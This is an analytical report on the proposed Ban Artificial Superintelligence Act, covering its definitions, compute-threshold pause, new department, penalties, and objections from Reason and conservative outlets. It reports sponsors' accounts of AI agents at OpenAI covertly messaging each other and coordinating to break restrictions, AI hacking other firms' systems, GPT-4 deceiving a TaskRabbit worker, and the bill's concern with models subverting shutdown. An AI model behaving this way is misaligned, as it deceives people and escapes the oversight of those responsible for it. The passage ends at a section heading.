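# The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: reactions and prospects in Congress

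## What does the bill say, and how far has it got?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most mental work), pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce the rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. In an Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged it unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control.

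Sanders, 85, is an independent senator from Vermont who has run for president twice. Casar, a Democrat from Texas, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the bloc of the party's left-leaning members. Sanders had already brought two other AI measures that year. The first, in March, was the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The second, in June, would create a sovereign wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The September proposal went further than either, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that no prominent American politician before Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence outright.

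"Superintelligence" has several meanings, but only the bill's own definition determines what it would prohibit. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the common meaning, which is AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could equal human reasoning. President Trump told the United Nations in the week of the bill's release that he would call all AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

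### Two dates in September

On 3 September the sponsors released only a one-page summary and a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which described the legislation as "forthcoming". Several outlets missed this, and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Sanders had introduced the legislation that day. The text came out twenty days later, and that afternoon Roll Call still described the proposal as unnumbered. The dates matter because the sponsors changed the central definition between the summary and the text.

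### The incidents and the argument

Sanders and Casar based their case on several incidents that came to light over the summer. They wrote most about one at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which became public in July. According to their 3 September release, more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the restrictions OpenAI had placed on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Investigators recovered some of the messages. One read "We should obey collective", and in another an agent announced that it had found a shared message board and other agents.

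The release describes the other incidents in a sentence or two each. It says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also says people had used AI to create new viruses, which the sponsors treat as showing that AI could help make bioweapons able to kill tens of millions. The release doesn't identify the viruses or the people who made them, and making such a weapon would take much more than creating a new virus.

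The sponsors use the companies' own promises to argue that these incidents justify a legal ban. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say the technology has now passed that point, that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to honor its pledge, and that a law should therefore hold them to it.

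This argument has a weakness, because all of these promises were conditional. A company can accept that its safeguards failed on a particular day but maintain that they are adequate now, in which case it has broken no promise. Casar in effect answers that the company should not be the judge. He said on 23 September that voluntary commitments based on a firm's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", and he had complained in the earlier release that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. This seems the stronger form of the argument, because it holds even if the summer's incidents were minor.

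Sanders puts more weight on the companies' admissions. He told reporters that if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. He warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and of dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system. He also argues that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of humanity by themselves, an objection that would apply even if the technology were under perfect control.

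### The ban and its two-part definition

The bill's first measure permanently bans building or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

Meeting either criterion is enough. The first compares an AI with people across a wide range of tasks, and it would cover even a perfectly docile system that was good enough at enough of them. The second doesn't require breadth, so an AI that was mediocre at law and bad at poetry would still meet it if it were able to overpower humanity.

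Neither part requires proof that a system has done harm. A main complaint in Reason's opinion piece against the bill, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is that the text appears to ban systems for what they could do. That description is fair, and the sponsors would be unlikely to deny it. They fear a catastrophe that the courts might not survive, so a law that applied only after the harm would be of no use to them.

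*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, used a wider definition. It covered systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance rather than just match it, and to do so in most domains rather than a broad range.

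Dropping "match" narrows the ban considerably. AI that matches human reasoning is AGI in the usual sense of the term, so the summary would have permanently banned AGI as well as superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios noted. Under the first wording, there was therefore a case for permanently banning a product that had just gone on sale. The second wording leaves more room to dispute that case.

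The other half of the definition changed less. The summary referred only to the "disempowerment of humanity", and gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. The later text adds humanity's destruction. Commentary from the first three weeks of September responds to the older wording, so some of its objections to the definition don't apply well to the actual bill.

### Precursor characteristics

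A second prohibition, which the 3 September summary did not set out, takes back much of what the narrower definition gave up. The bill also bans systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. From the accounts in Reason and Roll Call, they include:

- the capacity to automate AI research and development, or to greatly accelerate it;
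- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means giving real help to someone trying to make one;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

The sponsors' September release had also singled out the ability to subvert shutdown commands as something the law should forbid.

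According to Reason, which quotes and paraphrases the bill's operative text, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six traits. The ban covers both internal and external deployment. This is stricter than Stan's account, which draws on the sponsors' section-by-section summary and describes self-modification merely as a warning sign.

Those four verbs cover a lot of people. "Fund" covers investors, and "possess" would seem to cover anyone holding a copy of such a model, even someone who had no part in making it. Because the bill also mentions internal deployment, a company could not avoid the ban by keeping its most capable system off the market and using it only in its own laboratory. Without that provision, the bill would have failed to stop the use of AI that automates AI research, the first trait on the list, because such a system would be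 most useful inside the company's own laboratory.

The bill uses that first trait to cover recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to arrive this way. Reason points out that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. When an interviewer asked Casar in November how a ban on RSI would work, he pointed to this bill, so he evidently thinks the precursor clause would ban it. The clause may also cover more than RSI, because it would apply to a tool that greatly speeds up human researchers but doesn't improve itself. People sharply disagree about whether AI already in use has some of the six traits.

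### The pause

The bill's second main measure would temporarily halt development of a wider class of systems, which it calls "advanced AI". Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

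The precursor ban therefore depends on what a system can do, while the pause depends on how much computing went into making it. Computing is much easier to check, since a developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run. But it is only a rough guide to danger. A small system that is good at hacking could fall below the pause's threshold and still be illegal under the precursor ban, while a large, harmless one would have to wait until the pause ended.

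Stan writes that the pause would take effect immediately and last until the department has a full staff and clear rules in place. The sponsors intend the pause to be temporary, but these two conditions set no time limit. It could run long because Congress has to provide the money, the Senate has to confirm the department's leaders, and federal rules ordinarily take months or years to write. An administration that disliked the department could delay these steps, although that would prolong the pause, which it would presumably dislike even more.

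### The department, charters and approval

The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban, the first new Cabinet department since Homeland Security in 2002. An expert Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give it independent scientific and technical advice. According to Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, the department would also monitor the most capable systems for dangerous abilities at every stage of their life, supervise the removal of such abilities (for example, unauthorized cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands), and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The removal task suggests that a developer whose system had a forbidden trait might be able to remove it and keep the rest of the system, though how to do this reliably with a large model is an open technical problem.

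After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. Separately, Roll Call reports that the department's rules would have to require companies to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Under American law, a national bank already needs a charter to exist, and a drug company needs approval for each new drug. The bill would require AI developers to get both a charter and product approval, in addition to submitting the plan. The plan may be the most demanding requirement, since it would involve the government before there is a system to test.

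### Prison and the corporate death penalty

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, these penalties apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent either the prohibitions or the pause, so a company that secretly continued a large training run during the pause would also face them, even if the run produced nothing like superintelligence.

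The bill's heavy criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, Reason reports. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. A prosecutor would therefore need to prove only that an executive knew there was a serious chance a system would have a forbidden trait and went ahead anyway. Developers often cannot predict which abilities a new model will have before they train it, and many have said so in public, which would make it harder for them to claim they were unaware of the risk.

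### Agreements with other countries

The bill's last main provision would require the new department to work with the State Department in pursuing international agreements to ban superintelligence. In their release, the sponsors also mention coordinating with allies and using export controls.

Casar himself noted that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement in place first. They argue that if the United States stops and China continues, China will reach superintelligence first and the world will be no safer. The bill instead starts the domestic pause immediately, with diplomacy to follow. In an interview with Cappelletti, Sanders responded by pointing to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. He urged Trump to do the same with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington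 that week. The precedent is good evidence that rivals can make a deal about a dangerous technology. It gives less support to pausing first, because Reagan negotiated limits that bound both sides and did not halt the American program while he waited.

### Where the bill stands

S. 5493 has been introduced in the Senate but, as far as press coverage shows, had gone no further by early December 2026. On 19 November, Reason linked to the "introduced in Senate" print, the first version of any Senate bill. News reports mention no hearing, committee vote or floor vote, and they do not name the committee responsible for the bill. Sanders's data center bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, but that is weak evidence of where this one went, because it also contains new crimes and a new Cabinet department, which other committees usually handle.

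Support in Congress appears limited. Cappelletti and Roll Call named no lawmakers backing the bill besides its two sponsors when they reported on its unveiling, though some AI company employees had signed a statement supporting it. Casar is the House sponsor. The bill number in press coverage applies only to the Senate version, because the House numbers its bills separately.

To become law, the bill would have to pass both chambers in identical form and then get the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

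## Would the bill outlaw AI that is already in use?

The most specific objection to the bill came from Del Schlangen, who argued in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026 that it would outlaw AI the leading laboratories are developing today. Schlangen took the main evidence from Sanders and Casar themselves. On a plain reading of the bill, the objection is mostly right, but the trait Schlangen discusses at greatest length, speeding up AI research, is harder to prove than two of the others.

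### The argument

Schlangen's reasoning runs like this:

1. The bill bans any system that displays even one precursor characteristic.
2. The first characteristic on the list covers any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.
3. In their press release of 23 September, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers".
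4. By the sponsors' own description, then, the bill would outlaw AI that already exists.

The third step is stronger politically than legally. To convict a company, prosecutors would have to show that its model had the trait, and a press release or Sanders's description of the product wouldn't prove that. The objection therefore depends on whether the technical evidence supports the sponsors' claims.

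Building a model before the law passed would not protect a company. The Constitution stops Congress from punishing acts that were legal when committed, but a company that continued to possess or deploy a banned model after the law passed would be committing a new offense. Press accounts of the bill mention no exemption for existing systems.

Together, Reason and Roll Call describe five of the six traits. Current models clearly have two of these, hacking and deceiving people. It is arguable whether they have the traits concerning AI research and weapons, and most of them probably can't modify their own functions. Since one trait is enough for a ban, the sixth could only add to the number of banned systems.

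### Speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the first trait comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

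METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The doubling is an uncertain estimate based on an index that combines many tests into one score. METR's best estimate of the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

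If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a total pace of 1.9 times the old rate means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If the total pace is 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. Most people would probably call the first a great acceleration, but many would hesitate to call the second one that. Schlangen accepts that "greatly" is open to debate here.

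Anthropic's rules define the word numerically, which the bill apparently does not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The company meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks it already has.

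That last inference is somewhat hasty, because the policy concerns overall capabilities and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. But Anthropic calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". If the company declared that it had crossed that threshold, its lawyers would struggle to argue that its models did not "greatly accelerate" AI research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A prosecutor could presumably subpoena the missing material, but a smaller company trying to work out whether its own model was legal could not.

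### Does "automate" mean the whole job?

Schlangen's second argument for the same conclusion is that no adverb qualifies "automate" in the bill, so a model that automates AI research is illegal whether or not it makes the research much faster.

The answer depends on how much of the research a model has to automate. If automating part of it is enough, the trait covers any model that can write and run the code for an experiment without help, and laboratories have had such models for some time. But the bill refers to "the process" of research and development, which more naturally means all of it, from choosing a question to judging the answer. American courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

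In November, public models were still some way from automating the whole process. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a separate METR study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave models many tasks that people had also done, and rated each task's difficulty by how long the people had taken. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

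But the models were weaker at work that called for judgment than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It works less well for tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

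So on the narrow reading of "automate", the models METR tested don't have the trait, but newer models may soon have it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the judgment gap closes too. Still, Congress would be unlikely to pass a law of this size and bring it into force much before the extrapolated date.

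METR's study also doesn't match the wording of the ban. The bill bans a *system* with a certain capacity, but METR measured a company, including its researchers, its computers and a whole family of models, some of them unreleased. A prosecutor would have to show that one model could greatly accelerate research, and a company might answer that the speedup came from using many models in many small ways.

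The trait is also a poor guide to immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic treats crossing such a threshold as a reason to take more precautions, while the bill would make it a reason to ban the model.

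### Hacking and deception

Schlangen's case would have been easier to make from hacking alone. The bill's sponsors already cite reported admissions by three companies that their AI had hacked into other firms' systems. If the sponsors describe these admissions accurately, they are much better evidence than a general statement about today's models, because they come from the companies a prosecutor would charge. Security firms use the same ability to find security flaws before criminals do, but the accounts of the bill describe no exception for defensive work.

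A company might argue that its public model refuses to hack and therefore doesn't "display" the trait. This defense is reasonable but would probably fail. The traits that Reason and Roll Call quote are capacities, and training a model to refuse leaves the capacity in place. Users regularly find prompts that get around refusals. The ban also covers internal use, so the company would have to explain the version in its own laboratory, which may not refuse at all.

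Existing AI can just as clearly deceive people, at least if the bill's wording is taken literally, and this ability is not new. In tests before GPT-4's release in 2023, a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit asked the model whether it was a robot, and it replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

It is hard to say where this trait, a capacity to deceive humans, stops. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, beat professional players partly by bluffing, and its makers trained it in eight days on a single server. It has a capacity to deceive humans, though nobody thinks it is a step toward the end of humanity. Any chatbot that can write a convincing false statement has that capacity too. If the clause means what it appears to mean, it would ban nearly every language model on the market, including many that are too weak to have any of the other traits.

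### Weapons and self-modification

Whether current models have the weapons trait is arguable because "uplift" is relative, and the accounts of the bill don't specify a baseline. A model that explains laboratory techniques gives some help to a person who knows nothing, but may not help a trained virologist with a good library. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help a novice make such weapons. Models have become far more capable since then.

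"Could not rule out" is not proof. A prosecutor would need an experiment in which people with the model got measurably further than people without it, and the developers or governments able to run one may not want to publish the details. Help with any one of the three kinds of weapon would be enough, and current models probably come closest in biology.

Self-modification is the trait that fits current models least well. Once a company has trained an ordinary language model, the numbers that determine its behavior stay fixed while people use it. A model that helps build its successor changes the successor's functions, not its own.

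It is unclear whether the bill would cover AI agents already in use. Many can save notes that alter how they act later, write themselves new tools, or edit the software that runs them. Whether any of these abilities counts under the bill depends on whether "its own functions" means the model or the whole product around it. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which suggests that gaining this ability would not immediately make a system illegal.

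### An undefined term and a low bar for guilt

Schlangen also criticizes the bill for leaving "recursive self-improvement" undefined. This probably matters less than Schlangen suggests, because the ban relies on the list of traits and a prosecutor wouldn't need the phrase. The vagueness of "greatly" matters more, because someone could go to prison over how it is interpreted. Courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a company reading METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would have trouble knowing whether the ban applied to it. Lorica, writing about regulation in general, also says METR's findings have made the question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement more pressing.

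The second criticism, that the heavy penalties also apply to reckless violations, is more serious. The leading companies have already published much of the proof that they knew of a substantial risk. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that it may be about to meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. An executive who signed such a filing and then approved the next model could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. The companies' warnings about their technology, which they publish partly for safety, would become evidence against them. This would give them a reason to test less and write less down, unless the law also required the tests.

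The one remaining defense is that the risk was justified. The Supreme Court usually defines recklessness as disregarding a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable, so a company could argue that it had good reasons to proceed, such as strong safeguards or a medical use. But if Congress had just declared the trait so dangerous that no one may possess a system with it, a judge might give that argument little weight.

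### What the computing threshold covers

The pause on advanced AI also affects existing systems, but here the test is a number. The line is 10^25 computing operations in training. For an ordinary language model, a good estimate of the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more.

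Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. Meta would have crossed it after about 4.1 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would come to about 6.6 × 10^24, below the threshold.

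A larger model does not always take more computation to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, many more than Llama, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. The formula understates the total for recent models because it leaves out the practice on problems that developers now give them after this first stage of training.

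By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, the threshold Sanders and Casar chose. The number can only have grown since then, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 almost certainly all exceed that threshold. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. Llama 3.1, a two-year-old model that anyone could download, falls well below the threshold in S. 2938 but above the one Sanders and Casar chose.

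The pause, as Stan describes it, stops work on advanced AI, so exceeding the threshold would not by itself make a model illegal to use. A chatbot sold today might remain available in its current form during the pause, unless the precursor ban forbade it.

### What the sponsors can answer

Casar has publicly answered worries about the bill's reach by saying that it would not pause all AI, which is true. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took well under a thousandth of the threshold to train, so Casar can support a pause and hope for medical breakthroughs without contradicting himself. But Schlangen's objection is to the precursor ban, which applies at any size and doesn't end when the new department opens. Casar drew reporters' attention to that ban when he presented the bill.

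The sponsors could give a better reply by citing the bill's general definition, which describes a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. A court could read the listed traits in that light and hold that a capacity to deceive counts only when it might lead to superintelligence. The ban would then not cover Pluribus or most ordinary chatbots, but it could still cover the most capable models, since people expect those to lead to superintelligence.

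The sponsors could also point out that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Developers might be able to remove hacking or weapons knowledge, with some drawbacks. But it is hard to see how they could remove the ability to deceive from a model that writes fiction, or the ability to speed up AI research from one that is good at programming.

The sponsors could also accept Schlangen's conclusion. Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its findings about Anthropic, and in an interview published five days later he proposed a narrower bill on RSI alone. He seems to regard the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research as the reason for a ban, so he would probably not mind that the ban covers the systems responsible. Sanders's statement at the bill's release, "You hit the brakes", suggests a similar view. This position is coherent, but it means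 telling the public that the law would probably take away products they use every day, which neither sponsor appears to have done.

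## Why do conservative critics object to the bill?

Schlangen's complaint is about which systems the bill would ban, but most of the conservatives who wrote against it in September worried more about who would enforce the ban. They distrusted a new federal department at least as much as they distrusted AI, and some suspected that Sanders, a democratic socialist, was using AI safety as an excuse to put the industry under government control.

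Conservative outlets' news reports were much milder than their opinion pages. The Washington Examiner reported the announcement in neutral terms. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, in the Daily Wire, set out the sponsors' case and contrasted it with a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina that had ended the day before, where governments backed "pro-innovation" policies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had told officials there that the worst outcome would be to miss out on AI. Chapados's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026), in The Blaze, mixed reporting with opinion. He thought the bill might please critics of AI but might also prove "a classic case of bloated leftism".

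### "Washington in charge of tomorrow"

The Blaze's fuller response was *Bern notice*, an opinion column by Justin Haskins published on 18 September, five days before the sponsors released the bill's text (Haskins, 2026). Haskins urges Americans to pay close attention to the proposal and grants that the dangers "deserve to be taken seriously", but he opposes the proposed remedy. His main objection, stated in the headline, is that the plan "puts Washington in charge of tomorrow". He also doubts that Washington could oversee the most advanced AI, because he thinks this would be harder than running a railroad or a postal network.

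Haskins can consistently worry both that the department couldn't understand AI and that it would be in charge of the future, because an agency can be bad at judging a product and still have the power to block it.

His comparison with railroads is weaker because the new department would license and inspect other people's products, which makes it more like the regulators of nuclear power and aircraft. Conservatives often cite Amtrak, the government-owned passenger railroad, as proof that Washington runs businesses badly. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, an opinion piece against an earlier Sanders plan, notes that Amtrak lost nearly $600 million on its operations in a year, a 15% improvement.

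Their record partly supports Haskins. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although utilities had also stopped ordering reactors. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, was too lenient with Boeing's 737 MAX. It left much of the safety checking to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Thomas Gallatin objected more strongly in The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), published on 9 September. He accepts that AI has problems but considers a new agency of "do-gooder" bureaucrats worse than "any realistic threat from the technology itself". He also predicts economic disaster and a lost race with China. Gallatin overstates the bill's scope when he describes a moratorium on all AI development. The sponsors' summary, already public when he wrote, limited the pause to advanced AI.

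### How much power would the department have?

The department could use charters, plans and product approvals to stop an advanced AI system at several stages. This would give it a lot of power over an industry that currently has no federal licensing body.

The department's power under the bill would mostly be to stop things. Accounts of the bill don't describe the department as owning shares in AI companies, sitting on their boards or running its own models. It could tell a company not to release a chatbot, but it would have no general authority to decide what the chatbot should say.

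Officials who can refuse permission can often get other things in exchange for granting it. In September 2025, for example, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses television stations, publicly threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours, though the commission had not revoked any license. Kimmel was back on the air within a week, after a public outcry.

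A similar threat against the maker of a chatbot could matter more, since hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots about politics. Mark Whittington had made a general version of this argument in June, in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI*. He wrote that AI runs on information and tyrannies thrive on controlling it, so nobody should trust the government with AI. The First Amendment would give companies a defense in court, but a company waiting for approval of a product worth billions might prefer to give in.

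The department's structure increases this risk. A Cabinet secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and the bill's expert advisory board would only advise. Gallatin imagines left-wing bureaucrats running the agency, but President Trump would choose the first secretary if the bill passed soon. That should worry Sanders's supporters as much as his critics, and it makes the argument about concentrated power stronger than its conservative proponents suggest.

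It is also unclear whether the ban would bind the government. Sanders and Casar wrote in their summary that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption in a 2019 case about the Postal Service. "Entity" may be broad enough to include the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If the ban didn't cover them, the government would be the only body allowed to build a technology that the sponsors consider too dangerous for anyone. With stakes this high, the bill shouldn't leave the question to a court when one added sentence could settle it.

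### The sponsors' reply

Sanders and Casar answer that a few unelected companies already hold this power. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," they say in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026).

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and the public cannot vote out their chief executives as it can a president. But a conservative can dislike both corporate and government power and still prefer corporate power, because companies compete with one another and cannot imprison people.

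The sponsors could give a better answer by pointing to the ban itself. If it worked and covered the government too, nobody could use superintelligence to dominate others, because nobody would have it. The worry about concentrated power therefore applies much more strongly to the charters, which would let officials decide who may build the advanced AI that remains legal, than to the permanent ban. Haskins conflates the two in the headline. Someone persuaded by that headline could still support a ban enforced by ordinary courts, without a licensing department.

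### Would charters protect the largest companies?

Another conservative complaint is that the regulations Sanders wants could strengthen the technology monopolies he says he opposes. Chastain (2026) made this argument in *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation*, published on the conservative legal site Legal Insurrection on 2 December. She was criticizing his approach to AI regulation generally, but the charters in this bill are an obvious way he could end up helping those companies.

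The usual reasoning is that the cost of complying with a rule doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over billions of dollars in sales, while a small one may run out of money waiting for approval. Whether this applies here depends on how small a company could be and still need a charter. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so reaching the bill's threshold for advanced AI would take

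10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $14 million. A well-funded startup can afford this, and the price falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies each year. Chastain's point therefore applies to more than a few very large companies.

Banking is a possible precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, well over a hundred new banks opened in the United States in a typical year. In the years after it, when regulators were much more cautious, only a handful opened each year. Low interest rates and a weak economy explain much of the decline, but existing banks still faced fewer new competitors.

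The pause could also help today's leading AI companies. If they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to train a better one, their rivals would have no way to catch up.

The rest of the bill, however, would badly hurt leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They have the most capable models, so they are the most likely to break the precursor ban, and the penalty includes dissolution. Their investors are also paying for rapid progress that the bill would forbid. The objection is strongest as a criticism of how the department might behave years later, once the pause had ended and the surviving companies had learned to deal with the department.

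### The penalties

Haskins's column mentions the 20-year prison term in its subheading, and Gallatin's title accuses Sanders of wanting to "criminalize" AI. Neither seems to have noticed that the sponsors' comparison with the unlawful development of nuclear weapons somewhat understates how harshly American law treats those weapons. Since 2004, anyone who knowingly makes or possesses an atomic weapon without authority has faced at least 25 years in prison. A 20-year maximum applies to helping a terrorist organization, or a state that sponsors terrorism, with a nuclear weapons program.

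The length of the prison sentence isn't extreme if superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe. *Reason*'s criticism about recklessness is stronger, because people know when they are building an atomic bomb, but AI developers may not know that their next model will have a forbidden trait.

Stoll reported that Sanders's office had not explained how the corporate death penalty would work or whether the government would sell off a dissolved company's assets. The answers matter a great deal for a company such as Google, because AI is only one part of its business. They also matter for safety, because someone would have to take custody of the illegal model.

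American law already has a similar penalty for banks. Since 1992, regulators have been able to revoke the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering, which people in the industry also call a death penalty. Regulators have been very reluctant to use it. TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money in 2024 and kept its charter, though it paid about $3 billion and had to accept a limit on its growth in the United States.

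One reason for reluctance is that nobody can undo the dissolution of a company. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had almost ceased to exist. If an AI company were dissolved after a conviction based on a disputed reading of "greatly accelerate", overturning the conviction would not restore the company.

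### Socialism by another route?

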